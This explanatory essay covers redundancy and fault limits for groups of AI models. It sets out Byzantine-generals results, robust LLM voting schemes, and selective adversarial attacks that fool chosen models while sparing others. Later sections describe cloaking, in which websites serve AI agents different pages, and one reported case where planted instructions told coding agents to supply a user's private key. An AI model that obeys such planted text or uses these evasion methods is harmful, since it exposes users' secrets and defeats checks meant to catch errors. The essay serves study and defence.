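Supporters and critics of redundancy argue about how likely an attack is to fool several members at once. Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers start by asking how many members can go wrong before the whole system does. They choose a number f, the fault limit, and prove that the system stays correct no matter what any f of its members do. On this view, agreement among AI systems deserves trust only if somebody can state f and give good reasons to expect that no more than f members will be wrong.

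### Three generals and one traitor

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, showed that three computers cannot cope with a fault in one of them if the faulty computer tells the other two different things. Engineers had assumed that the two good computers would outvote it. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the result as a story about an army in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, and engineers now use "Byzantine" to describe a member that may do anything.

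In the story, a commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to lieutenants who can communicate only by messenger. Any of these officers, including the commander, may be a traitor who lies at will. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- all loyal lieutenants obey the same order;
- if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

With a commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor makes this impossible. To see why, compare two situations:

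- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor, and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat.
- The commander is a traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal, and truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages in both cases, "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. If the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. Lieutenant 1 can't tell the two cases apart and so has to attack under a treacherous commander as well. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to follow the commander's order to retreat. Under a treacherous commander, one loyal lieutenant then attacks while the other retreats, which breaks the first condition.

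Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander ordered, then follows the majority of the three reports, including their own. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report honestly, so they end up with the same three reports. If the commander sent "attack" to two of them and "retreat" to the third, all three will attack.

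It takes at least 3f + 1 participants to cope with f traitors, which means four for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three. Lamport and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If six generals could cope with two traitors, then three generals could cope with one by each playing the parts of two of the six, because the traitor would control only two parts. But it is impossible for three generals to cope with one traitor.

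The number of messages needed for this protection rises steeply with f. Unforgeable signatures make protection easier because they stop a lieutenant from misquoting the commander, and Pease and colleagues needed only 2f + 1 computers when they used them. In a later note on the paper, Lamport reports hearing from a former Boeing employee that the company's passenger-plane engineers learned of the work in 1986 and designed for such faults, while its military and space-station engineers did not understand the problem.

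### Voting with a trusted counter

Each of the three traffic-sign classifiers from earlier sends a single label to an ordinary program that counts the votes, and the classifiers don't send one another messages. As long as that program works properly, no classifier can report different labels to different recipients, and a simple majority is enough. If f votes are wrong, f + 1 correct votes will outnumber them, so the system needs 2f + 1 members. Three members can tolerate one fault, and five can tolerate two. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, gives 2f + 1 as the standard rule for a voter.

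The rule depends on being able to trust whatever counts the matching answers. A short program that compares labels is probably trustworthy. The synthesizer in Perplexity's Model Council is harder to trust because it is also a language model, and text planted in the answers it reads could deceive it too.

The rule also assumes that every member outside the f faulty ones is right. Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting relies on all working processors producing the same output from the same input. Copies of a program normally do, but trained models often don't. On many of Machida's traffic signs, one member was already wrong by accident, and three members can tolerate only one fault. A realistic f therefore has to cover accidental mistakes and deliberate deceptions combined.

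### Overlapping measurements

Counting votes works for labels, but two sensors measuring a distance will rarely report the same number. In Marzullo's method, each sensor instead reports a range that should contain the true value. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the ranges. The method therefore finds the lowest and highest numbers that lie in at least n − f ranges, and reports the range between them.

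Suppose three sensors each report a range for the distance to an obstacle 41.5 metres away, and the designer has allowed for one false reading. The combined range then runs from the lowest to the highest distance that lies in at least two of the three ranges.

| Case | Sensor A | Sensor B | Sensor C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is far off | 38–42 | 41–45 | 70–74 | 41–42 |
| C is slightly off | 38–42 | 41–45 | 43–47 | 41–45 |
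| B and C are both far off | 38–42 | 71–75 | 70–74 | 71–74 |

When C is far off, its range overlaps with no others and has no influence on the result. The system can also detect that C is wrong, because C's range misses the result entirely.

A small error does more damage. C's range now overlaps with B's, so the result extends to 45 metres and its midpoint moves from 41.5 to 43. The system no longer detects a fault in C. The true distance is still inside the result, as the proof guarantees, but an attacker who stays within the fault limit has made the measurement less precise.

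Two false readings exceed the limit, and the protection fails completely. The result is almost 30 metres too far away, and the check for faulty sensors flags A, the only sensor that was right.

A faulty sensor can also do harm by reporting too wide a range. If C reported 30–60 metres while A and B were correct, the result would be 38–45 metres, which is wider than either correct reading. Marzullo proves that at least 3f + 1 sensors are needed to guarantee a result no wider than the range of some correct sensor, even if the faulty ones report ranges of any width. The generals problem requires the same number, although here each sensor sends the same reading to every recipient.

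A control program that receives a range also needs a rule for using it. Marzullo gives the example of a relief valve on a reaction vessel, which should open if any pressure in the range is above the safe maximum. The valve will sometimes open unnecessarily, but leaving it closed could risk an explosion.

### Panels of language models

Several recent designs apply these ideas to panels of language models, where some members may be hostile. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describes a system called DecentLLMs that has two groups of models. Workers answer the question independently, and evaluators score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. Each evaluation is then a list of five numbers, which can be treated as a point in five-dimensional space. For each answer, the system combines the evaluations a₁,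 …, aₙ by finding their geometric median, which is the point z that minimises

‖z − a₁‖ + ‖z − a₂‖ + … + ‖z − aₙ‖,

the sum of its distances to all the evaluations. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

The more extreme a false score is, the further it shifts an average. The geometric median resists this because each evaluation has the same pull on it, however far away it is. In Jo's worked example, eight honest evaluators gave the winning answer an average of 88.75 out of 100, and a ninth, dishonest one gave it 0. The plain average of all nine scores is 78.9, but the geometric median is 88.2.

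DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult exam questions correctly, against 64 and 50 for two schemes in which models vote on one leader's answer. Jo did not run the rival schemes but assumed that they would settle on an answer about a third or halfway down the ranking, so the comparison is weak evidence that DecentLLMs is better.

Jo tested resistance to attack on only one question, starting with eight honest evaluators and adding dishonest ones, who gave full marks to a planted answer and zero to the honest workers' answers. The system still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators, but it chose the planted one with seven, although eight of the fifteen evaluators were honest. The paper states its limit inconsistently, since one version allows seven dishonest evaluators out of fifteen and another allows six.

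An honest majority stops the geometric median from moving arbitrarily far, but a large dishonest minority can still push it towards the edge of the honest scores. Those scores varied widely, with one answer getting anything from 17 to 94. Jo acknowledges that such disagreement gives dishonest evaluators more room to move the median. The planted answers were also easy to spot, because Jo made them by inserting advertisements and changing numbers at random.

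Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, do without separate evaluators. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each model exchanges answers with its neighbours in a network and then does the following:

1. It scores its own answer and each neighbour's answer.
2. Among the answers it scored below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
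3. It revises its own answer in the light of the rest, and the process repeats.

An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relied on each model's self-reported confidence, which a hostile model could exaggerate. The newer method ignores any claim a model makes about its own reliability.

If every model ignores some of its neighbours, the network could break into groups that no longer influence one another. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues require the network to be "(F + 1)-robust", meaning that for any two non-overlapping groups of models, at least one group must contain a model with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Then, even after every model has ignored F neighbours, at least one model's answer can still reach all the others, directly or through other models.

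In the main tests, one of seven models was an attacker that gave a weak model's answers and claimed complete confidence in them. On 100 mathematics problems, a majority of the honest models was right 78–79% of the time, compared with 38–49% under CP-WBFT. On a set of competition problems, with four GPT-5.6 Sol models facing three attackers, the honest majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 10% under CP-WBFT.

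These differences are large, but they are stronger evidence that the method limits damage than that it improves answers. The stronger honest models in the first test were right 77–81% of the time before they exchanged any answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol had solved every competition problem on its own. The attacker also followed a fixed script and did not try to persuade the others.

Lee and colleagues set F to 3 in a network of seven, although the generals' formula allows only two traitors among seven. They can exceed that limit because they prove something weaker, which is that every answer a model keeps scores at least as high, in that model's own judgement, as the worst-scored answer from a reliable model. This doesn't guarantee that the models will settle on the right answer. If the question contains something that makes models prefer a wrong answer, the scores will be wrong too. Lee and colleagues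 do count honest models that make mistakes as faulty, and in the main tests the three faults they allowed for were the attacker and two weaker honest models.

Even a formal certificate of agreement can be misleading. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, built a protocol for at least 3f + 1 agents, of which at most f are hostile. It certifies a verdict once 2f + 1 agents have signed it, so at least f + 1 of the signers must be honest. But when they checked the protocol, they found a case in which two hostile agents out of ten had reversed the result. Five honest agents judged the evidence for a claim insufficient, and three judged that it supported the claim. The two hostile agents sided with the three, which tied the vote, and the protocol's published tie-break rule favoured "support". Because f was 2, five signatures were enough for a valid certificate.

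Xu and Ounis fixed this by refusing to certify ties. The winning verdict is guaranteed to be the most popular one among honest agents only if it leads by more than f votes, because up to f of its votes may be hostile. They chose not to require such a lead because the protocol would reach a decision less often.

### Treating wrong answers as crashes

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, make more optimistic assumptions. Their system, from the software company Lyzr, splits a job into small steps, has five models attempt each step and takes a majority vote. If the vote is close, it can use up to thirteen. They treat wrong answers as "crash faults", on the grounds that models don't actively try to defeat the vote, and so argue that the system needs only 2f + 1 agents instead of 3f + 1.

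A crash fault normally means a machine stops responding, which is easier to handle than a wrong answer that looks like a right one. The 2f + 1 figure is still correct for this system, but only because a central judge counts the votes, as with the traffic signs. Calling the errors crashes leaves attackers out of the analysis without reducing the number of agents needed.

The reliability figures also assume that the models' errors are independent and that models which err don't tend to give the same wrong answer. Under those assumptions, five models that are each wrong 5% of the time produce a wrong majority about 0.12% of the time. With thirteen models, Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million steps. A single planted document could break both assumptions, and Patel and colleagues accept that voting can't correct an error that every agent shares.

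The target is hard to guarantee even without an attacker. Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. They also give a bound for correlated errors, in which p is each model's error rate, ρ is the correlation and P is the error rate of the vote if errors are independent:

error rate ≤ (1 − ρ)P + ρp.

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.08, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, which is over a thousand times the target. The formula gives an upper limit, so the actual error rate may be lower. But it guarantees 3.4 errors per million only if the correlation is below 0.0001. Patel and colleagues put the tolerable correlation at about 0.99, which doesn't follow from their bound.

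### Deceived members are not broken machines

All these proofs assume a limit on the number of members that have broken down or fallen under an attacker's control. That makes sense for computers, because taking over three servers is usually more work than taking over one. But a doctored traffic sign can fool every classifier that processes it with no extra work from the attacker. The vote can then be wrong even though every classifier is running as its developers intended and none has been taken over.

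Lamport and colleagues recognised this limitation. When they apply the story to real computers, the commander is an input device, such as a radar, and the lieutenants are the processors that use its data. They warn that if the device supplies meaningless values, their method can only ensure that all the processors use the same value. A doctored sign corresponds to a disloyal commander. If every classifier reads it as 70, all the loyal lieutenants have obeyed the same order, and the second condition doesn't apply because the commander was not loyal. For important inputs, Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate devices, which helps against a doctored sign only if the sign doesn't fool those devices too.

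A fault limit can still be useful if designers count deceived members instead of captured ones. For a given input, let m(ε) be the largest number of members that give a wrong answer after any one change of size ε or less. This includes members that were wrong already. A majority vote among 2f + 1 members then keeps the right answer under every allowed change exactly when

m(ε) ≤ f.

The voting rule determines f, but m(ε) depends on the models and has to be established separately. Testing gives only a lower bound on m(ε), since a better attack might fool more members. A guarantee needs a proof that no allowed change fools more than f members, and it holds only for the kinds of change the proof covers. When a language model reads a web page, even defining the allowed changes is hard, because an attacker can write whatever they like.

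### What standards and the law require

Safety engineers have long worried that a single cause could make several parts fail. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. A manufacturer may split a grade D requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to grade B, but only if it analyses dependent failures and shows that the elements are sufficiently independent.

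The analysis covers common-cause failures, such as the loss of a shared power supply that disables both elements, and cascading failures, in which one element's fault causes the other to fail. Running the same software twice doesn't by itself justify a lower grade. Marzullo's method similarly requires sensors that "fail independently".

By the same reasoning, shared training data could be a common cause of failure in two sign classifiers. But ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cyberattacks on vehicles. Passing an analysis of dependent failures would not show how many classifiers a determined attacker could fool.

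The European Union's AI Act is less specific about redundancy. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical solutions should fit each system's risks and context. Robustness "may be achieved via technical redundancy solutions such as backups and fail-safe plans", according to a summary by the data-security company Securiti. Redundancy is therefore optional, and the article sets no fault limit or test of independence.

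The EU AI Act mentions redundancy for errors and faults, and covers attacks in a separate paragraph. That paragraph, as reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, calls for measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". A provider that installs three classifiers follows the Act's suggestion about faults, but still has to consider inputs designed to fool them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses the difficulty of applying these provisions and aims to inform the technical standards that will fill in the details.

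Those standards are late, which is one reason the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives for amending the Act. According to *Article 15* on the unofficial guide artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and toys. Cars are largely outside Article 15 because the Act leaves them to the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles.

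The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A council of models that only improves an office assistant's answers would not qualify.

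## Can an attacker choose which models are fooled?

The argument about deciding votes holds only if an attacker can pick which members to deceive. Since 2017, researchers have tested how precisely an attacker can choose, mostly with image classifiers and more recently with language models. On the web, an attacker may not need a specially crafted input, because a site can often identify which AI system is visiting and give it a different page.

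### Searching for a selective change

A selective attack looks for the smallest change δ to an input x₀ that makes the attacked models output a wrong label uₐ while the others still output the true label u₀. Searching for δ using labels alone is hard because most tiny changes to a picture leave every label unchanged, so the attacker can't tell whether the search is getting closer.

Attackers therefore replace the labels with a loss, a number that falls as a model gets closer to giving the answer the attacker wants. A selective attack adds up one loss term per model:

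J(δ) = sum over attacked models of Lᵢ(x₀ + δ, uₐ) + sum over spared models of Lᵢ(x₀ + δ, u₀).

Here Lᵢ(x, u) is small when model i is confident that x has the label u. Attacking a model and sparing it differ only in the label used in its term.

Khan and colleagues used the squared distance between the probabilities a model gives and the probabilities the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker wants a model to read a handwritten 0 as a 9. If the model gives "0" a probability of 0.7 and "9" a probability of 0.3, its term in the total is 0.7² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98. When those probabilities change to 0.1 and 0.9, the term falls to 0.02. An attacker with white-box access can calculate how each pixel affects the total, change all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeat. This usually finds a change that works, but it may not be the smallest one.

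### An example with two classifiers

Two very simple classifiers show what sparing a model costs. Each looks at two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and answers "yes" if its score is positive:

- f₁ = x₁ − 0.5
- f₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 0.5

At the point (1, 0.2) the scores are 0.5 and 0.26, so both classifiers answer "yes", which we assume is correct. The table shows some changes an attacker could make. The size of a change is the straight-line distance moved, and a score of 0 or less counts as a wrong answer.

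| Change | Size | f₁ | f₂ | Classifiers fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 | Neither |
| Lower x₁ by 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.04 | Both |
| Lower x₁ by 0.5 and raise x₂ by 0.1 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.04 | Only the first |
| Lower x₁ by 0.16 and x₂ by 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.34 | −0.004 | Only the second |

The smallest change that fools the first classifier is lowering x₁ by 0.5, but this also fools the second. Raising x₂ slightly as well keeps the second classifier correct and doesn't affect the first, which ignores x₂. This increases the total change by only about 2%, from 0.50 to 0.51. Fooling only the second classifier requires no extra change, because the smallest change that fools it happens to leave the first one correct.

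Fooling one model without fooling another can also require a larger change to the input. If the second classifier were f₂ = 0.99x₁ + 0.14x₂ − 0.6, it would depend on almost the same thing as the first. After lowering x₁ by 0.5, the attacker would have to raise x₂ by more than 0.55 to keep f₂ positive, for a total change of about 0.74. An attacker limited to a total change of 0.6 could fool the first classifier, but not without also fooling the second.

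### When selection is impossible

If two models are identical, an attacker can't fool one without fooling the other, however large the change to the input. Even when two models differ, it can be impossible to fool a particular one alone. If the second classifier were f₂ = x₁ − 0.6, every input that fooled the first would also fool the second, because any x₁ of 0.5 or less is also below 0.6. The attacker could still fool only the second, for example with an x₁ of 0.55.

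An attacker who can fool one model while sparing any one of several others may not be able to spare them all at once. Suppose one classifier's score is always the average of two others' scores. If both of those scores are positive, so is their average. An attacker may be able to fool the averaging classifier while sparing either one of the others, but not both.

These classifiers' scores are weighted sums, which makes it easier to search for a change that fools only the models the attacker chooses. *Attack Some while Protecting Others* (Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the search becomes a linear program if the attacker measures a change by the total size of its changes to individual features, or by the largest of them. Standard software can then find the smallest change that works or establish that there isn't one. There is no such guarantee for neural networks, so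 a failed search may only mean that the attacker didn't search hard enough.

Features shared between attacked and spared models make it harder to fool only the attacked ones, but don't necessarily rule it out. Belavadi and colleagues suggest that such an attack becomes impossible once every feature that an attacked model relies on also matters to some spared model, because the attacker has to alter features that matter to the attacked models and avoid those that matter to the spared ones. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it fails in the two-classifier example. The first classifier relies only on x₁, which also matters to the second, yet the attacker can fool the first alone by changing x₁ and adjusting x₂ to offset the effect on the second.

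### Hiding from one face recogniser and not another

Oh, Fritz and Schiele (2017) ran an early experiment with a benign purpose in *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection A Game Theory Perspective*. They imagined someone who uploads photos to a service and wants that service, but nobody else's software, to recognise the people in them. They used 4,820 cropped photos of 366 people and four neural networks of different design. Their loss function weights each model's term, so the user can choose how much fooling one model matters compared with helping another recognise the person correctly.

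The table shows the percentage of photos in which the networks identified the right person. Where there are two networks, the figure is their average.

| Attacked | Spared | Limit on size of change | Attacked networks: before and after | Spared networks: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | None | 1,000 | 87.8 → 4.0 | – |
| GoogleNet | AlexNet | 1,000 | 87.8 → 8.7 | 83.8 → 97.9 |
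| AlexNet, ResNet152 | VGG, GoogleNet | 1,000 | 87.4 → 17.7 | 87.0 → 97.7 |
| AlexNet, ResNet152 | VGG, GoogleNet | 2,000 | 87.4 → 3.8 | 87.0 → 97.8 |

The attack on GoogleNet was weaker when it also had to avoid fooling AlexNet, and attacks that had to fool two networks but not two others were weaker still. Doubling the permitted change to the photos more than made up for this, but it caused small visible blemishes.

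The spared networks did better on the altered photos than on the originals. This follows from the loss, which leads the search to keep adding changes that make a spared network more confident of the right person. Those changes also correct some mistakes the network would otherwise have made. A defender who watches for drops in confidence may therefore see nothing unusual in the spared networks.

These results account for the resizing and rounding needed to save a picture as a file, but not for a recogniser that uses countermeasures. Against the ordinary attack on GoogleNet, blurring the photos raised recognition from 4.0% to 22.2%. A selective change must satisfy more conditions, so it could be more fragile, but Oh and colleagues didn't test it against blurring.

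### Friends and enemies

In *Friend-safe adversarial examples in an evasion attack on a deep neural network*, Kwon, Yoon and Choi (2017) tested the military version of the idea, with one enemy classifier and one friendly one. On handwritten digits, their method always fooled the enemy classifier and never fooled the friendly one. The longer 2018 version by Kwon and colleagues reported the same result on small colour photographs.

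Kwon and colleagues also measured how much they had to distort the pictures. Forcing the enemy to give a particular wrong label took a distortion of 2.18 on digits, compared with 1.54 when any wrong label would do. On the photographs, the figures were 49.02 and 27.61. (The digit and photograph figures aren't comparable with each other, since a small colour photograph has about four times as many values to alter.)

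The perfect score is a modest result because the test used only one enemy system, one friendly system and tiny pictures. A later test on a harder task fell short of it. In *Toward Selective Adversarial Attack for Gait Recognition Systems*, Kwon (2023) attacked systems that identify people by the way they walk. The altered recordings fooled the enemy system 98.5% of the time, but the friendly system identified only 87.3% of them correctly. The friendly system may have made some of those errors without any attack, but a commander still could not assume that it was safe.

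### Choosing any subset

An attacker can choose which models are fooled even when the models share a design, although most of these experiments used models of different designs. Khan and colleagues showed this with digit-reading networks that differed only in their random starting values.

Four networks have 15 non-empty subsets. For each subset and each of 25 pictures of a zero, Khan and colleagues tried to make the networks in the subset classify the picture as "9" while the rest still classified it as "0". They succeeded in every case, with two different search methods. They also succeeded for all 15 subsets when they picked a random wrong label for each attacked network.

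This is the clearest evidence that an attacker can choose which models are fooled. It also suggests that near-identical models, unlike identical copies, may respond differently to the same attack if they were trained separately. That counts against a natural argument for using them, which is that an attack should fool all of them or none.

However, the pictures were simple grey images, 28 pixels wide, on a plain background, which left a lot of room to add marks that only one network responds to. The attacker also knew every parameter of every network, including the ones the attack was not supposed to fool.

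Khan and colleagues also checked how the attacks affected a network that the attacker had not considered. This outside network's average confidence in the true label was 0.843 after an ordinary attack on a single network, and 0.778 after an attack that fooled one network and spared another. Sparing one model did not protect the outside network, whose confidence was, if anything, slightly lower. An attacker can therefore choose the outcome only for models included in the search. If a system has a secret member, the attacker can't count on it being either fooled or spared.

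### Models that answer different questions

Several models often analyze the same picture for different purposes, such as estimating a person's age or checking for glasses. Belavadi and colleagues asked whether an attacker could change one of these answers without changing the others. A teenager who alters a photo to pass as old enough for a job, for example, wouldn't want the software to classify them as middle-aged or flag the photo because another detail no longer fits.

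They trained four classifiers on photographs of celebrities to judge gender, glasses, age (under 30 or not) and whether the person was "pretty", a label that came with the dataset. They then attacked the gender classifier on 993 photos. The table gives each classifier's accuracy. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Attack | Gender | Glasses | Age | "Pretty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.76 | 98.69 | 85.70 | 81.77 |
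| Ordinary attack on gender | 0 | 50.45 | 40.79 | 35.65 |
| Attack on gender that spares the other three | 0 | 96.68 | 89.53 | 71.20 |

The ordinary attack also did serious damage to the other classifiers, and left the one for glasses no better than chance. The selective attack was just as effective against the gender classifier but prevented most of the damage to the others. An attacker who ignores the other models is therefore likely to cause errors in them too, while one who accounts for them can avoid most of those errors. An alarm that looks for implausible combinations of answers is probably more likely to catch the first attacker than the second.

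Attacking several classifiers at once was harder. Under a different limit on the size of the change, an attack on gender that spared the other three classifiers cut the gender classifier's accuracy to 13.6%. An attack on gender, glasses and age that spared "pretty" cut their accuracy to 45.72%, 30.92% and 42.70%, respectively. Each classifier has only two possible answers, so accuracy of about 46% means the attacker has hardly any control over the answer.

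By changing the weights in the loss, the attacker could cause more errors in the targeted classifier, but this also caused some more errors in the one meant to be spared. On a second set of faces, Belavadi and colleagues attacked gender classification and tried to spare age classification. With a fifth of the weight on the attack, the gender classifier was still right 60.9% of the time and the age classifier 96.3%. With four fifths of the weight on the attack, the gender classifier's accuracy fell to 34.2%, while the age classifier's fell only to 93.4%.

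Belavadi and colleagues also attacked networks that had seen adversarial examples during training, which is a common way to make a model harder to fool. These networks were harder for the attacker to fool but also harder to protect from being fooled, because the attacker's adjustments had less effect on them in either direction. This suggests that hardening the members of a group makes it more difficult to choose which ones are fooled, as well as making each one harder to fool.

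These experiments don't settle what would happen in a vote. The models in a vote all answer the same question, so they are more likely to rely on the same features than a classifier for glasses and one for gender are. Khan and colleagues' work on digits is closer to a real vote in that respect, but digits are further from real pictures. In all the image experiments with neural networks, the attacker altered data files rather than objects in front of a camera.

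### Language models and multimodal models

Research on selective attacks against large modern models is scarce. In October 2025, Dubrovsky and colleagues described the area as largely unexplored. They ran their own tests, with 285 reworded exam questions, on Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are small by current standards at 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

Dubrovsky and colleagues found that ordinary attacks were poor at singling out one model. One attack replaced words with plausible alternatives and another introduced small spelling errors, but both tended to reduce all the models' accuracy by similar amounts. The gap between the chosen model's loss of accuracy and the others' rarely exceeded 5 percentage points, short of the 10 the researchers required to call an attack selective. They then added a rule that accepted a rewording only if the chosen model got the question wrong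 and the others got it right. With this rule, they report finding attacks selective enough to change the models' ranking.

They also tried a method that needs no access to the chosen model's parameters. Another language model writes many paraphrases of each question, and the attacker keeps those that fool the chosen model without changing the other models' answers. The attacker can then train the paraphrasing model on those paraphrases and repeat the process.

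An attacker can improve the odds of fooling only the chosen model by trying many paraphrases. Suppose, for illustration, that a paraphrase has a 5% chance of fooling the chosen model, and that in 90% of those cases the other models still answer correctly. Each paraphrase then has a 4.5% chance of being selective. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 paraphrases has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that is. The attacker must be able to query all the models but doesn't need to know how they work. However, these paraphrases may exploit an accident of wording and stop working when the developer updates the model.

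Stronger evidence shows that an input can single out one large model, although it comes from work on protecting data. In *Catch-Only-One*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) wanted to let a data owner release pictures that only one approved model could use. Their method relies on the first step of a neural network, which multiplies the input by a fixed table of weights, W. For some changes δ to the input, the product Wδ is almost zero, so these changes barely affect the network. Another network has different weights, so the same change may disrupt it completely.

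The two-classifier example shows this on a small scale. The first classifier doesn't use x₂, so an attacker can lower x₂ by 0.33, just enough to make the second classifier wrong, without changing the first one's score. A photograph has thousands of values, so an attacker has far more ways to change it without affecting one network's output.

On a standard set of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, the approved network's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 80.2%, while every other network tested fell to about 0.1%, no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues report that with Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, two models that answer questions about images, the approved model kept nearly all of its accuracy and the unapproved one did little better than chance.

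An attacker could use this method against a group of models and would need to know only the model they wanted to spare. But Wang and colleagues deliberately made the pictures unreadable to people, and a simple check for heavily distorted images might reject them. The disrupted models would also tend to make unrelated mistakes, so the attack could block a decision but would be a poor way to force a particular wrong answer.

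Hu and colleagues' selective images are closer to a practical attack because they exploit differences in how models prepare images for processing. Other research has more often aimed to disrupt every model at once. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025), for instance, describes single altered images that made all the multimodal models in a test group produce incoherent or confidently false text. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the existing work tests models that handle images and text, that fewer attacks target audio and video models, and that researchers have no common way of evaluating attacks. Khan and colleagues showed that an attacker could fool any chosen subset of four digit-recognition models, but nobody has yet shown this for current frontier models.

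### Showing each system a different page

Someone who controls a website can more easily choose which models to fool. When a program requests a web page, it normally sends a line of text, called the user agent, that identifies the program. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude use different names when they fetch pages for their users, so a site can be set up to send each one a different page.

The main difficulty of a selective attack with an adversarial example is that one change, δ, has to fool some models and spare others. A website can avoid this by giving each target model its own change, δᵢ, and giving the original page to the models the attacker wants to spare. The attacker then doesn't have to find one change that does both, know any model's parameters or keep the change small. Serving different pages also undermines the argument that a group is safer because a single input must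 fool several members at once.

Dishonest sites have long shown search engines one page and people another, a practice called cloaking. In October 2025 the security company SPLX applied it to AI systems, using its own test sites to serve altered content to AI crawlers. This took only one rule, which sent a different page if the visitor was ChatGPT. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the technique worked against OpenAI's Atlas browser as well as the crawlers of ChatGPT and Perplexity, and described the user-agent check as trivial.

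Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, used cloaking to steal a secret. People who visited the test site saw ordinary documentation for programmers, while AI agents saw instructions to prove their identity by supplying a private key stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded against the coding tool Cursor whether it ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test was small, used older models, and distinguished AI agents from people rather than one AI system from another. A site that can read the visitor's name could do either.

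*Time* magazine has since adopted the technique for advertising. Digiday reported in July 2026 that *Time* was serving ads to AI agents on behalf of clients such as the bank Ally, so that the agents would repeat information about the brand in their answers. According to MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier*, *Time* does this with an advertising company called Mobian, and the technology site The Register reproduced the effect with simulated crawlers.

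*Time* labels the material as advertising, so this is not an attack in the same sense as a stolen key. But Fast Company Middle East points out that the AI system's answer may leave out the label. It also describes a more aggressive approach by a company called Oasy, which inserts an advertiser's message meant specifically for the bot.

*Time*'s site also distinguishes between machines. According to API Evangelist (2026), it treats Google's crawler as a search engine and sends it the normal page. API Evangelist first concluded that the site blocked three AI crawlers, including those of ChatGPT and Claude, but requests sent under the same names with a different program received the pages and the ads. The site was evidently reacting to something besides the name, and an outsider who tested it in only one way would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

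### How common it is

The best measurement so far suggests that sites often refuse AI systems but rarely deceive them. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. They made the requests under the names of fifteen visitors, eight of them AI systems, and compared each response with what an ordinary browser received at nearly the same moment. Because pages change between visits, they also fetched each page several times as a browser to measure the normal variation.

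A visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User received the same page as the browser on 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and a different page on 5%. Most of these differences had nothing to do with AI. An invented research bot also received a different page on 2.9% of sites, so at most 1.7 percentage points depended on an AI system's name.

Chen and colleagues then read the suspicious passages by hand. Only four sites addressed AI systems in text that browsers never received. On two of them the text was documentation for coding agents, and on a third it was a note for AI readers. The fourth was a major news publisher, whose pages for AI systems carried a bank's sponsored text that neither browsers nor Google's crawler received. This matches the reports about *Time*.

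These figures could miss some cloaking. Chen and colleagues sent requests under the AI systems' names but from other network addresses, so a site that checks addresses could have shown its special page only to the real systems. They also tested Anthropic's real fetcher on 326 pages. It received 77% of the pages that their imitation had been refused, so real AI products are probably refused less often than the 21% suggests.

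Websites that refuse some AI systems and not others can cause those systems to disagree, even when nobody intends to deceive them, because the systems receive different pages. Of the 1,522 sites that refused at least one AI name, 726 refused all eight and the other 796 refused only some. Many of these were only turning away crawlers that collect training data. But when Chen and colleagues gave language models a block page in place of the real one, the answers nearly always changed in a way that mattered to the user.

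An AI agent that tries to hide by calling itself an ordinary browser may still be recognizable, because agents differ from people, and from each other, in how they connect and behave. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) examines how to tell AI agents apart by the timing of their requests, the technical details of their connections and the way they interact with a page. A site that could do this reliably could decide which page to send without relying on what a visitor calls itself.

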